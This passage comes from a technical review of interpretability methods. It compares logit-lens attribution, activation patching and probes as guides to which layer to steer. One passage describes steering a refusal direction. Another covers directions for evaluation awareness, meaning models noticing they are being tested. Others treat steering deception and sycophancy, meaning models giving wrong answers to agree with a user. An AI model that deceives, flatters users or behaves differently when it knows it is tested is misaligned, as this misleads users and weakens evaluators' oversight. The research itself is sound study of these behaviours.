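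Steering at layer 8 alone increased the happiness that probes detected at that layer, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the ratings did not change. Steering at layers 7 to 14 together made the effect last to the output. A difference-of-means direction worked at a single layer. It also changed the ratings of other emotions less than the probe direction did, though its largest effect on the intended emotion was smaller.

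Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair. But they measured it with a different probe at each layer, so the vector may have stayed in the residual stream along a direction that the later probes and components did not respond to. Either explanation is consistent with the difference of means working, since it may have pointed in a direction that later components use. In the three-component model, a vector along a works while a vector along b fades, even though both start at the same layer.

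In many models, layers also counteract one another during ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, where researchers usually steer.

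To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, they scaled up the earlier layer's output. The next layer's opposing output grew almost in proportion. They then examined this response along the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output. Along many directions the response was close to −1, meaning that the next layer removes a change completely, as component 3 does with b. Along others it was around 0.5, meaning that the next layer increases the change by half.

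Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this correction may be one reason steering often needs very large strengths. They propose steering along directions that the next layer does not correct, but they tested neither idea. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, which several of the best-known tracing experiments used, so results from GPT-2 may understate how much newer models counteract a steering vector.

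### A comparison in two reward models

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared attribution with patching directly in two reward models. A reward model reads a question and an answer and gives a score that stands in for a human's judgement. Developers use these scores to train chat models. A reward model is usually a language model with its unembedding replaced by a single vector w_r, so the score is

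r = w_r · h_last + constant

Each component's share of the score is the projection of its output onto w_r, just as its share of a logit difference is a projection onto w_A − w_B.

Skywork and ArmoRM each have 32 layers, with two sublayers per layer. Nadaf ranked the 64 sublayers in each model once by the size of their attribution and once by the size of their patching effect. To measure the patching effect, Nadaf replaced a sublayer's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one. The rank correlation would be 1 if the two rankings were identical and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

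| Type of question | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork, the MLPs in the last three layers had the largest attributions for helpfulness, while the first two MLPs and the first attention sublayer had the largest patching effects. Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance, and explains the difference by redundancy, in that other components can make up for a late MLP but not for damage to the earliest layers.

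This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, because patching all 64 sublayers took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about ten seconds for attribution. The attribution results are better supported, since the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each category, for both models.

Another difference is that attribution used each sublayer's output only at the last token, while patching replaced it at every token. The first MLP's output depends heavily on which word is at each position, so replacing it throughout an answer is almost the same as replacing the answer's words. Early layers would therefore probably rank highly under this kind of patching on any judgment task.

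The last MLP had the largest attribution but almost no patching effect. Redundancy also cannot explain this result, because only the normalisation comes after that MLP. Perhaps the MLP contributed a similar amount to the score of both answers. Its attribution would then be large, but swapping the two outputs would change little.

Nadaf's steering experiment gave a more favourable result for direct projections. He built directions for six concepts, such as agreement, verbosity and hedging, and added each to the residual stream at several strengths. In Skywork, ranking the directions by their alignment with w_r gave the same order as ranking them by how much they raised the score. The score rose almost linearly with strength, as we would expect if few or no components processed the vector after it was added. In ArmoRM, the alignments and effects were both much smaller, and the two rankings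 agreed less closely.

### Attribution and measured effects at the same position

In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attribution with measured effects at matching positions, using two recent language models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B, and 64 Wikipedia passages. They removed what a layer or sublayer had written at one position, let the model finish its run, and recorded the change in the logit of the token it had originally predicted. They then checked how well each method predicted that change.

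The table gives the correlations for SmolLM3 and then OLMo3.

| Method | Whole layers | Attention sublayers | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.04 / 0.12 |
| The same with the Jacobian lens | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
| Attribution patching | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.71 |

With the positions matched, attribution's correlations are positive but close to zero. Gu and colleagues conclude that the direct path to the output accounts for only a small part of a component's effect. Attribution patching has higher correlations because its gradient includes the indirect paths. It was less accurate for MLPs than for attention because later layers respond less linearly to a change in an MLP's output.

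These figures are averages of correlations within each layer, so they measure how well a method predicts when a given layer matters, not how well it ranks layers against one another. Gu and colleagues calculated attribution from the change in the logit lens reading at each layer, and the standard formula might do somewhat better.

The result does not contradict the close agreement between attribution and path patching in the greater-than task, since both methods measured direct effects there.

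### Why one direction per token is not enough

Gu and colleagues trace the weakness of lenses to their use of a fixed direction for each token at each layer. In the model itself, the direction that raises a token's logit depends on the context, because later layers combine the hidden state with information from earlier tokens. For a token v, they call this direction the lexical readout:

b(v) = Jᵀ(w_v − w̄)

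Here w_v is the token's vector in W_U, and w̄ is the average of all tokens' vectors. J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers at one hidden state, whereas the Jacobian lens averages the Jacobian over many contexts.

The more a token's readout varies, the worse any fixed direction must match it. Let κ be the average cosine between the token's readouts in different contexts. Gu and colleagues prove that over many contexts,

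average cosine between a fixed direction and the readouts ≤ √κ

Let b̄ be the average of the readouts after each is scaled to length 1. A fixed direction r of length 1 has an average cosine of r · b̄ with the readouts, which cannot exceed the length of b̄. The squared length of b̄ is κ, the average cosine between pairs of readouts, so the average cosine between r and the readouts is at most √κ.

For example, suppose a token's readout is (1, 0) in half of all contexts and (0, 1) in the other half. Two readouts chosen at random have a cosine of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so κ is 0.5 and the limit is about 0.71. The direction (0.71, 0.71) reaches this limit.

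Halfway through the models, the limit was 0.30 for SmolLM3 and 0.35 for OLMo3. This limit applies to the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, and to any fixed steering vector for a token. At layer 16 of OLMo3's 32 layers, the directions from the logit lens and the Jacobian lens were 75 and 77 degrees from the readout. Even four layers before the output, they were at least 41 degrees from it.

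A fixed vector can still steer. If the response is linear, a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the readout has to be about 3.3 times as long as one along the readout to have the same effect on the logit. The limit may also be less strict in practice. Gu and colleagues measured readouts for single tokens in unrelated passages, and readouts may vary less across prompts of one kind, or for a behaviour that involves many tokens.

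Their alternative, LexFrame, passes the hidden state through the model's own later layers but limits how much information moves between positions. LexFrame[0] allows none, and replaces the attention output at each later layer with an estimate of its typical value for that input. LexFrame[1] lets the state attend to earlier positions, but those positions cannot exchange further information among themselves. Each higher order allows one more round of attention, and with enough rounds the result is the model's own output.

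Halfway through both models, LexFrame[1]'s directions had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true readouts. LexFrame also predicted the effects of removing a layer's output better than attribution patching did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.90. To make these predictions, Gu and colleagues ran LexFrame with and without the layer's output and took the difference, so they did not need to assume that the effect was linear.

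Another test measured how well each lens predicts the effect of patching a whole hidden state. It replaced the state at one position with a state from another position at the same layer, then compared the change in the model's output with the change in each lens's reading. The rank correlation between the two changes was 0.11 and 0.16 for the logit lens, 0.28 and 0.24 for the Jacobian lens, and 0.94 and 0.95 for LexFrame[1]. Two states can therefore have similar logit lens readings but produce very different outputs.

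LexFrame[1] gets much of this accuracy from running most of the remaining computation. In the middle layers, its output is often already the model's final answer, so it reveals less about what the hidden state itself contains. It also takes more computation than finishing the run. For a researcher who has enough compute to patch, it is mainly useful as evidence of why the lenses that use less compute fail.

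### Measuring a token and writing it

The true readout raises a token's logit fastest, but it may raise other tokens' logits almost as fast, so even this direction is not the best for producing the token.

Suppose the later layers triple the first number of a hidden state and leave the second unchanged. The tokens' vectors in W_U are (1, 1) for "London", (1, −1) for "Paris" and (−2, 0) for "the". Their average is (0, 0), so the readout for "London" is (3, 1). Adding (3, 1) changes the last hidden state by (9, 1), which raises the logit of "London" by 10 and that of "Paris" by 8. A vector of the same length along (1, 9) raises the logit of "London" by only 4.2, but lowers those of "Paris" and "the" by 2.1 each. It therefore raises "London" relative to "Paris" by 6.3, compared with 2 for (3, 1).

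Gu and colleagues call this second kind of direction the lexical basis:

s(v) = J⁺ s_v

Here s_v is the change to the normalised last state that comes closest to raising v's logit by 1 and leaving the other logits unchanged. J⁺, the pseudo-inverse of J, gives the smallest change at the earlier layer that comes closest to producing s_v. The readout and the basis point the same way only if the later layers and the unembedding stretch all directions equally.

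The first test was to move hidden states a short distance along each direction and check whether the chosen token's logit rose more than any other's. It did in 98% and 100% of cases with the basis, but in only 56% and 79% with the readout.

In a second test, they tried to make the model's second choice overtake its first by moving one hidden state farther and farther until the prediction changed. They counted a change as clean if it shifted the probabilities of the other tokens by less than 0.1 nats. The table gives averages over layers for SmolLM3 and then OLMo3.

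| Direction | Predictions changed | Changed cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 69% / 81% | 49% / 57% |
| Jacobian lens | 78% / 79% | 49% / 51% |
| True readout | 95% / 97% | 63% / 67% |
| True basis | 90% / 97% | 73% / 85% |
| Basis from LexFrame[1] | 89% / 95% | 71% / 82% |

The fixed directions changed most predictions despite being far from the readout, which confirms that a poor match makes steering less efficient but doesn't prevent it. But the target was easy, since it was the model's second choice, which needs the smallest push. The basis also must be recalculated for every hidden state, whereas a difference of means can be reused on any prompt.

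The distinction between measuring and writing may help explain why probes often steer poorly, since probes aren't trained to find directions that later components respond to.

### When attribution is the better measure

For some questions, the total effect is the wrong quantity to measure. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies how models handle contradictory examples in a prompt. A typical prompt gives four equations with the operator hidden, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and asks for the answer to a fifth. In the conflicting version, one of the four uses a different operator from the other three.

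One wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across four Qwen3 and Llama models and two such tasks. In 81% of the sums that Qwen3-4B got wrong because of that example, the model had followed the example's wrong operator. Jiao and colleagues wanted to find the attention heads that respond to the conflict by favouring the wrong rule.

They argue that patching cannot isolate the heads that resolve the conflict. If an early head carries information about the wrong example, and a researcher replaces its output with its output from a prompt without a wrong example, the conflict disappears. Later heads then have nothing to resolve, and the early head gets a high score even though it does not resolve the conflict. Attribution leaves the conflict in place and measures what each head contributes given the information it received.

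The same problem occurs in the three-component model. Patching component 1 fully restores the answer, but *a* is turned into a preference by component 2, which attribution correctly identifies.

Jiao and colleagues scored each head by how much its attribution shifted from the correct rule towards the wrong one when they added the conflicting example. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in late layers, as we would expect from a direct score. The researchers acknowledge that attribution does not guarantee causal influence, so they also switched off the top 5, 8 or 10 heads and measured accuracy on prompts with a conflict.

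Switching off the chosen heads improved accuracy in all four models. The relative gain was 10.3% in Qwen3-0.6B and between 0.9% and 4.3% in the other three. Switching off random heads lowered accuracy every time. The chosen heads therefore contribute to the errors, but in most of the models they account for a small part of them. Self-repair may also have reduced the measured gains.

Path patching would avoid their objection to ordinary patching, because it can leave the conflict in place for the other heads. The objection also matters less for steering. An early head that passes on the wrong example's rule is a false positive in a search for the heads that resolve the conflict, but it may be a good place to prevent the error. In the same study, switching off certain early and middle heads improved accuracy by up to 11.1%. These heads attended heavily to one example, and their output changed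 most when that example was wrong.

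## Which layer to steer, tested against trying every layer

Steering at each layer in turn shows which layer works best for a given behaviour, and whether a method that takes less compute would have picked the same one. Billa tested a score based on the logit lens this way and found that it usually picked the best layer or the one next to it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that steering works best a few layers before the concept becomes readable with the lens. The two findings therefore favour different layers, and the studies also measured different things.

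### A score based on the logit lens

Billa's score, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first at a given layer. For example, "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," should continue with "Thursday". Random guessing would score almost zero because the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. Computing A_lin requires no training, and one run per prompt is enough to score every layer.

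The main tests used Gemma 2 2B, whose 26 layers are numbered 0 to 25, and five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences, analogies, and word transformations such as opposites. In each family, Billa chose one answer as the target, such as "November" for sequences. The steering direction was the difference of means between prompts with that answer and all other prompts. Billa added it to the other prompts at each layer in turn and recorded how much the target's probability rose.

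In all five families, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Across the 26 layers, its rank correlation with the steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87. When three of the families were tested in Gemma and three larger models, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.93.

Two quantities that both rise with depth will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Across all five families, the correlation between A_lin and the steering effect was 0.78, and controlling for layer number lowered it to 0.51. It remained significant in every family except geography. But this control removes only a straight-line trend, so two curves that both stay near zero and then rise sharply would still correlate. Billa also found that among layers where A_lin was above zero, the score still correlated with the steering effect, while depth alone did not separate good layers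 from bad ones.

However, a measure that uses no information about the target answer predicted how well steering worked about as accurately. This measure is how much the logits change when small random vectors are added at a layer. The less the logits changed, the better steering worked, with correlations from −0.73 to −0.99. In three of the five families, this correlation was stronger than A_lin's. So part of A_lin's success may come from general differences between layers rather than from where the model represents a particular answer.

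A researcher choosing a layer needs to know how much of the best layer's effect the recommended layer achieves. The table compares the logit lens with the tuned lens. The number after each target is how many prompts have that answer.

| Family and target | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Share of best effect | Tuned lens's choice | Share of best effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies, "dark" (3) | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
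| Arithmetic, "9" (74) | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequences, "November" (10) | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word transformations, "thin" (4) | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography, "Spanish" (56) | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

The logit lens found or nearly matched the best layer in four of the five families, while the tuned lens did so in only one. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output from every layer, so it may score well at layers where the answer is predictable but not yet in a form that the unembedding can use.

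Two of the logit lens's four successes rest on averages over only three or four prompts, which include much that is specific to those prompts. Always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, would have done nearly as well as the lens, achieving at least 99.6% of the best effect for sequences, analogies and word transformations, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography. The lens has a much clearer advantage over the default of steering at the middle layer, which had almost no effect on these facts.

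If the last layer is left out, the lens picks the best layer for geography too. The last layer's result for geography is suspect, which is a good reason to leave it out. At that layer, the logit lens performs the same calculation as the model's own output, so A_lin should equal the model's accuracy, but it was 28% while the model answered 60% of the prompts correctly. The lens probably normalised the last hidden state twice, because common software returns that state already normalised. A difference of means computed from already normalised states would also have the wrong scale for steering, which could explain why steering at layer 25 failed.

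### Predicting which concepts respond to steering

Billa also used the score to predict whether steering would work for a concept at any layer. The test used two-answer families, such as Europe or Asia and solid or liquid, with similar numbers of prompts and similar wording. Of the 25 families, 24 gave usable steering results. The correlation between a family's highest A_lin and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models: Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

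Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens never detects and steering never affects. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia and Gemma, but it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each figure is based on 9 to 14 families.

In Gemma, the continent family had a peak A_lin of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.198. The plant-or-animal family had a higher peak, 0.49, but steering raised the probability by only 0.038. For even and odd numbers, the peak was 0.27 and the rise was 0.006. When Billa read that steering direction with the lens, "odd" ranked below 13,000th, so the direction did not promote the word it was meant to produce.

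The prediction worked only when the prompts were closely matched. Across families whose prompts differed in form and in the number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant, so the score may be a poor way to compare behaviours that need different kinds of test.

### Whether direct readability explains the effect

Billa explains the results with an approximation. If C stands for the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, then

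C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

On this account, steering works when C(d) gives the target token a high score, and A_lin is high at layers where this is likely.

The approximation leaves out every layer after the steered one. This matters little at layers 22 to 24, where only one to three layers follow. At layer 13, twelve layers follow, and any of them could turn d into a change in the answer or cancel it. The approximation cannot show which will happen. For example, Mo and colleagues' drug-name directions worked at layers 8 and 10 of a 32-layer model, where more than 20 layers follow.

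In three models, Billa found that A_lin predicted the steering effect better than C(d) did, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 compared with 0.73 to 0.84. The explanation implies the opposite, because C(d) is computed from the vector that the researcher adds, while A_lin is computed from ordinary hidden states.

The choice of outcome also favours the lens. A_lin measures whether the unembedding can produce the right next token from a hidden state, and the steering effect is a change in the probability of one such token. A vector added shortly before the output can raise that probability directly. The experiments therefore show which layers can be steered to change the next token, and these may not be the layers where steering can change the content or tone of a whole reply.

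Billa generated longer completions in two demonstrations. In the first, adding a direction from London to Paris at layer 22 changed Gemma's completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13 had no effect.

The second concerned refusal in a 16-layer Llama model. Refusal has no single correct token, so Billa replaced A_lin with a measure of how well the refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Across the eight layers tested, this measure correlated with the steering effect at 0.945. The measure was already 0.988 at the middle layer, and steering worked from that layer onwards. The warning against steering in the middle therefore applies to the factual answers but not to refusal.

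### Probing and steering peaks in three multimodal models

Wang and colleagues tested the common practice of steering at the layer where a probe works best. They steered emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they scored each layer by how well a probe trained on emotional audio or images recognised the same emotion in text.

They built each steering direction by subtracting the mean of the neutral examples from the mean of the emotional ones, after removing the two directions along which the data varied most. They scaled the vector to a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length, usually 12%. They then used a separate classifier to measure the emotion in texts of up to 80 tokens. The sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni covered 28 layers, three emotions and two strengths, with 100 texts for each combination, or 16,800 texts in all.

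| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The best probing layers ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the model, while the best steering layers were all between 48% and 74%. Wang and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is a misleading guide to which layer to steer, and recommend steering between about half and three quarters of the way through.

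They had decided in advance to count a mismatch if the peaks were at least five layers apart or if the correlation was below 0.30. All three models met the first condition and none met the second. Layers that were better for probing therefore also tended to be somewhat better for steering, but the single best probing layer was a poor guide to the best layer to steer.

One reason may be that probe accuracy often levels off, which makes it almost arbitrary where exactly it peaks. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe had reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, which was also the best steering layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probe performance varied little from three eighths of the way through the model onwards. The scores for the layer it used and the best layer differed by at most 0.006, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

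Taking the earliest layer that comes close to the peak would have worked in Qwen2.5-Omni but not in MiniCPM, where the probe peaked nine layers before steering did. But MiniCPM's steering peak could be noise, because the steering effect was so weak. When Wang and colleagues steered that model towards joy at four layers together, joy rose by only 0.022, with a 95% interval that included zero. The evidence for the recommended band therefore comes mainly from two models.

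### How much the layer matters

Wang and colleagues describe the difference between good and bad layers in Qwen2.5-Omni as about 26-fold. The figure comes from steering towards joy on 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Rise in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

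The 26-fold gap compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Between single layers, the gap is about sevenfold, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. The ratios are also unstable because the effect at layer 27 is so close to zero that a small error in it would change them greatly.

Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.131, and steering three more layers adds another 0.397. Adding layers therefore gives the larger absolute gain, although Wang and colleagues argue that the gap comes mainly from the layers' position rather than their number. Separating the two effects would also require steering four late layers together, or one middle layer with a larger push.

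The full sweep is better evidence that the position of the steered layer matters. Joy rose most at layer 18, by 0.194, and hardly changed at layers 25 to 27. The effects on anger and sadness were small, peaking at 0.079 at layer 17 and 0.040 at layer 20 respectively. In a separate test with four layers steered and GPT-5.5 judging the texts, joy rose by 0.246 but anger and sadness by only about 0.02. The result about layers therefore holds mainly for joy.

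Steering at several layers at once may help, wherever those layers are. Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B around layer 9, where all their probes performed close to their best, but their probe direction changed the model's ratings only when they added it at several layers. A sweep that tests one layer at a time could therefore miss layers that work well when steered together.

### When the emotion word becomes readable

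Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to explain why late steering failed in Qwen2.5-Omni. They recorded the layer at which the word for the target emotion first entered the lens's top 50 tokens, which they call vocabulary commitment. Across 30 prompts for each of three emotions, the median was layer 23. The word typically ranked around 10,000th before that layer, then jumped to first or second.

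They report that steering peaked at layer 19, the probe reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, and vocabulary commitment, when the emotion word became readable, came at layer 23. The order of the first two is uncertain because the peak in the sweep was at layer 18 or 20, depending on steering strength. Either way, steering worked best three to five layers before vocabulary commitment.

Their interpretation, that the model's words are fixed by layer 23 and a later vector can't change them, cannot be true in general. The final logits depend directly on the last hidden state, so a large enough vector there will change the next word. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector, for example, made a model begin its answers with "To". More plausibly, a late vector can make particular words more likely, while an earlier one also changes what the remaining layers compute. A text can be joyful without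 containing the word "joy", so making that word more likely may not be enough.

Wang and colleagues then tried to predict the best layer L from two factors, how well a probe works there and how many layers remain:

steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here L_max is the last layer, θ is the minimum useful accuracy, and τ is the number of final layers to rule out. Suppose θ is 0.54, τ is 0, and accuracy is 0.60 at layer 20 and 0.62 at layer 27, the last layer. Layer 20 scores 0.06 × 7 = 0.42. Layer 27 scores 0.08 × 0 = 0, despite its higher accuracy.

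With θ and τ chosen separately for each model, the rule picked the measured peak layer for Qwen2.5-Omni and was one layer off for Phi-4. For MiniCPM, it picked layer 10, but the measured peak was layer 19. The two successes are weak evidence because two numbers were adjusted to match a single peak for each model. Fitting the rule this way also requires running the sweep first, so it saves no work.

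### Why the two studies disagree

Billa recommends steering at the layers where the lens decodes the answer most reliably, while Wang and colleagues found that the best layers came earlier than those where the lens could decode the emotion. The choice of models does not seem to explain this difference. In Qwen2.5 7B, Billa's score peaked at layers 25 and 26 of 28, and steering tended to work better at layers with higher scores. The language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni is also based on Qwen2.5 and has 28 layers, yet emotion vectors had almost no effect from layer 25 onwards.

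A more likely explanation is that Billa measured the probability of one next token, while Wang and colleagues measured the emotion of a whole text. Zahedi and colleagues saw a similar contrast within a single model, where the logit lens gave good directions for setting the next word but poor ones for changing a fact that later positions use.

The length of the answer probably doesn't determine which layer works best. Panickssery and colleagues also measured a single token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and found the best layers near the middle. The letter that matched the behaviour varied from question to question, so the vector could not work by favouring one letter. Steering at a late layer seems to suit cases where the concept is itself the next token.

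The studies also steered different kinds of concept. One of Billa's two-answer families covered positive and negative sentiment. Its peak A_lin in Gemma was only 0.13, and steering raised the target word's probability by just 0.019. Judging by that score, steering sentiment should have little effect, yet Wang and colleagues steered joy more successfully than any other emotion. Facts do not always require late layers either. The drug-name directions worked early in the model because the researchers added them at the drug's name, before the information had moved to the end of the prompt. Where in the prompt a vector is added may matter more than whether it represents a fact or an emotion.

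Differences in injection strength could also explain part of the conflict. Billa added each difference of means at its natural length, while Wang and colleagues scaled every vector in proportion to the hidden state's length. Suppose two groups of prompts differ by 3% of the hidden state's length at layer 13 and by 30% at layer 23. Steering at natural length would then push the later layer ten times as hard, relative to its hidden state, and make late layers look better. In Wang and colleagues' study, a push of 12% may have been too weak to change the model's words at the last layers, where a stronger one might have worked.

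Of these explanations, the difference in outcomes has the most support from other experiments. Differences in steering strength could also explain the results, because neither study tried a wide range of strengths at every layer. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by steering both facts and emotions at every layer of the same model, with strengths set to several fractions of the hidden state's length. For now, the evidence favours late layers for forcing a particular next word and middle layers for behaviour that continues throughout a text.

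### Readable directions that steer badly

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested steering outside language models, on three speech recognition models that transcribe some groups of speakers less accurately than others. They tried to reduce the errors by steering recordings from a group with more errors towards the representation of a group with fewer.

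Probe accuracy did not consistently predict the best layer to steer. When Bourrel and colleagues steered Whisper along the difference of means between male and female speakers, the correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004. The probe was best at layer 9, and steering was best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, with the probe best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. However, none of the 22 settings they retested lowered the error rate by as much as one percentage point, so noise may have affected the ranking of layers.

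An experiment in a third model, Wav2Vec2, shows that a probe can be a misleading measure of success. At the layer after the steered one, a probe classified 8% of the male speakers' recordings as female before steering and 99.87% after it, which looks like a nearly perfect result. But at the last layer the share rose only from 40% to 41%, and the transcriptions had slightly more errors than before steering.

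Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a readable direction with no measurable effect on a language model. They inserted a mistake into a model's written reasoning and let it continue. The model sometimes ignored the mistake, sometimes corrected it, and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. In Gemma 2 9B, probes could tell these cases apart well above chance, but the logit lens could not. Its readings of the answer token differed by only 0.017 on average between cases where the model ignored the mistake and those where it followed it.

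The researchers added a probe's direction for following the mistake at layer 21, using 11 strengths from −10 to 10. Where the model had ignored the mistake, steering never produced a wrong answer in 726 attempts. Where it had followed the mistake, the error rate stayed between 88% and 97%, compared with 94% without steering. Random directions gave much the same results.

Jia and Mu also tried steering at nine layers across the model and found no effect at any of them. But the model had ignored the mistake in most of their test examples, so the result is weak evidence about whether steering at another layer could stop the model from following a mistake.

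The push may also have been too small. The direction had length 1, so the strongest setting added a vector of length 10. If the average hidden state had length 772, as in the Gemma model mentioned earlier, this would be a push of about 1.3% of that length, compared with the 12% Wang and colleagues used. When Jia and Mu steered with eight directions from a probe instead of one, they changed 14 of the 57 examples in which the model had followed the mistake. Using more directions may have helped partly by making the total push larger.

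Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that described the user either as a real person or as an AI evaluator. In six models, this direction separated test questions from ordinary conversations, but it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer.

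Steering along the direction nevertheless made models mention it more. Heidari and colleagues had a judge grade this from 0 to 3. In Qwen3-8B, the average grade rose by about 1.5, but only in a narrow band of layers. In two Olmo models, the largest rises were about 0.7 and 0.2. These experiments used pushes as large as the average hidden state, which may be why Heidari and colleagues found an effect and Jia and Mu did not. Pushes that large can damage the output, and Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some settings.

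The effective layers can also change during training. In the Olmo models before fine-tuning, the layers that responded to steering were scattered. After supervised fine-tuning, the response was concentrated in fewer layers, and these changed little in later training. A sweep on a base model may therefore be a poor guide to which layers to steer in its chat version.

### Choosing a window of layers by measured effect

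Bajwa and Poesio measured the effect of steering at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, rather than using a probe to decide where to steer. They chose the five consecutive layers with the highest total effect.

To measure the effect, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. The readout R is the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO". The effect compares the steered readout with the normal readouts for transcripts with and without the behaviour:

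effect = (R_steered − R_without) / (R_with − R_without)

If R is normally −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.4 for deceptive ones, and steering raises the honest value to −0.1, the effect is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Layers chosen for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

The detection layer fell inside the steering window only for deception, where detection was almost perfect at every layer from 11 to 20. For the other two behaviours, steering worked best at much earlier layers than detection did, as Wang and colleagues found in two of their three models. But layers 6 to 10 are earlier than the band they recommend, which would be roughly layers 15 to 23 in this model.

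Adding up single-layer effects did not reliably predict the effect of steering the whole window. Bajwa and Poesio chose each five-layer window using difference-of-means vectors at strength 1. When they steered all five layers at that strength, the effect was 0.30 for deception but −0.53 for sycophancy, which is the wrong direction. A strength of 1 adds the full average difference between examples with and without the behaviour at each layer, so steering five layers at once probably pushed the model's activations far beyond those of normal examples.

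Steering at a window chosen with this readout may also have little effect on the model's replies. For high-stakes situations, the judged urgency of replies rose from 4.1 to 7.5 out of 10 at strength 2 on prompts like those used to build the vectors, but only from 1.7 to 2.4 on real conversations. On new deception prompts, no setting changed the judged deceptiveness by more than 1.4 points. A sweep finds the best layers for the outcome it measures, so a researcher who wants to change replies should measure replies in the sweep.

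### Making a shortlist

A score that takes little compute can still help decide which layers to include in a sweep. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by d′, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are relative to their spread, and compares the ranking with full sweeps. On open-ended answers, steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement. The best of the top three layers achieved 100%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110.

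d′ can keep rising after a probe's accuracy has levelled off, so this need not conflict with the poor record of probes, even though both measure how easily two groups can be told apart. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a classifier is right 97.7% of the time when d′ is 4 and 99.997% when it is 8, so accuracy rises by only about 2 percentage points when d′ doubles.

The results depended on which tokens the activations came from. The 89% and 100% figures used activations averaged over tokens. With activations from the prompt only, the medians were 80% and 99%. With activations from the last token only, the top three layers had a median of 90%, but in Qwen they were far from the best layer for hallucination, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). *TopoSteer* (2026) also ranks layers without steering runs, using the geometry of the differences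 between paired examples, and then steers several of the top-ranked layers together.

A full sweep finds the layer that works best on average, but a different layer may work better for a given prompt. *Where to Steer* (2026) therefore trains a small predictor to choose a layer for each prompt, and compares it with the best fixed layer from a sweep.

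## Sycophancy and trained preferences as test cases for the methods together

Researchers have applied the logit lens, activation patching and steering to sycophancy, sometimes in the same model, so the methods' findings can be compared. In most of these experiments, a model can answer a question correctly but gives a wrong answer because someone has asserted it. In related experiments, researchers look for the layers where training has made a model prefer some replies to others.

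### Prompts with and without an opinion

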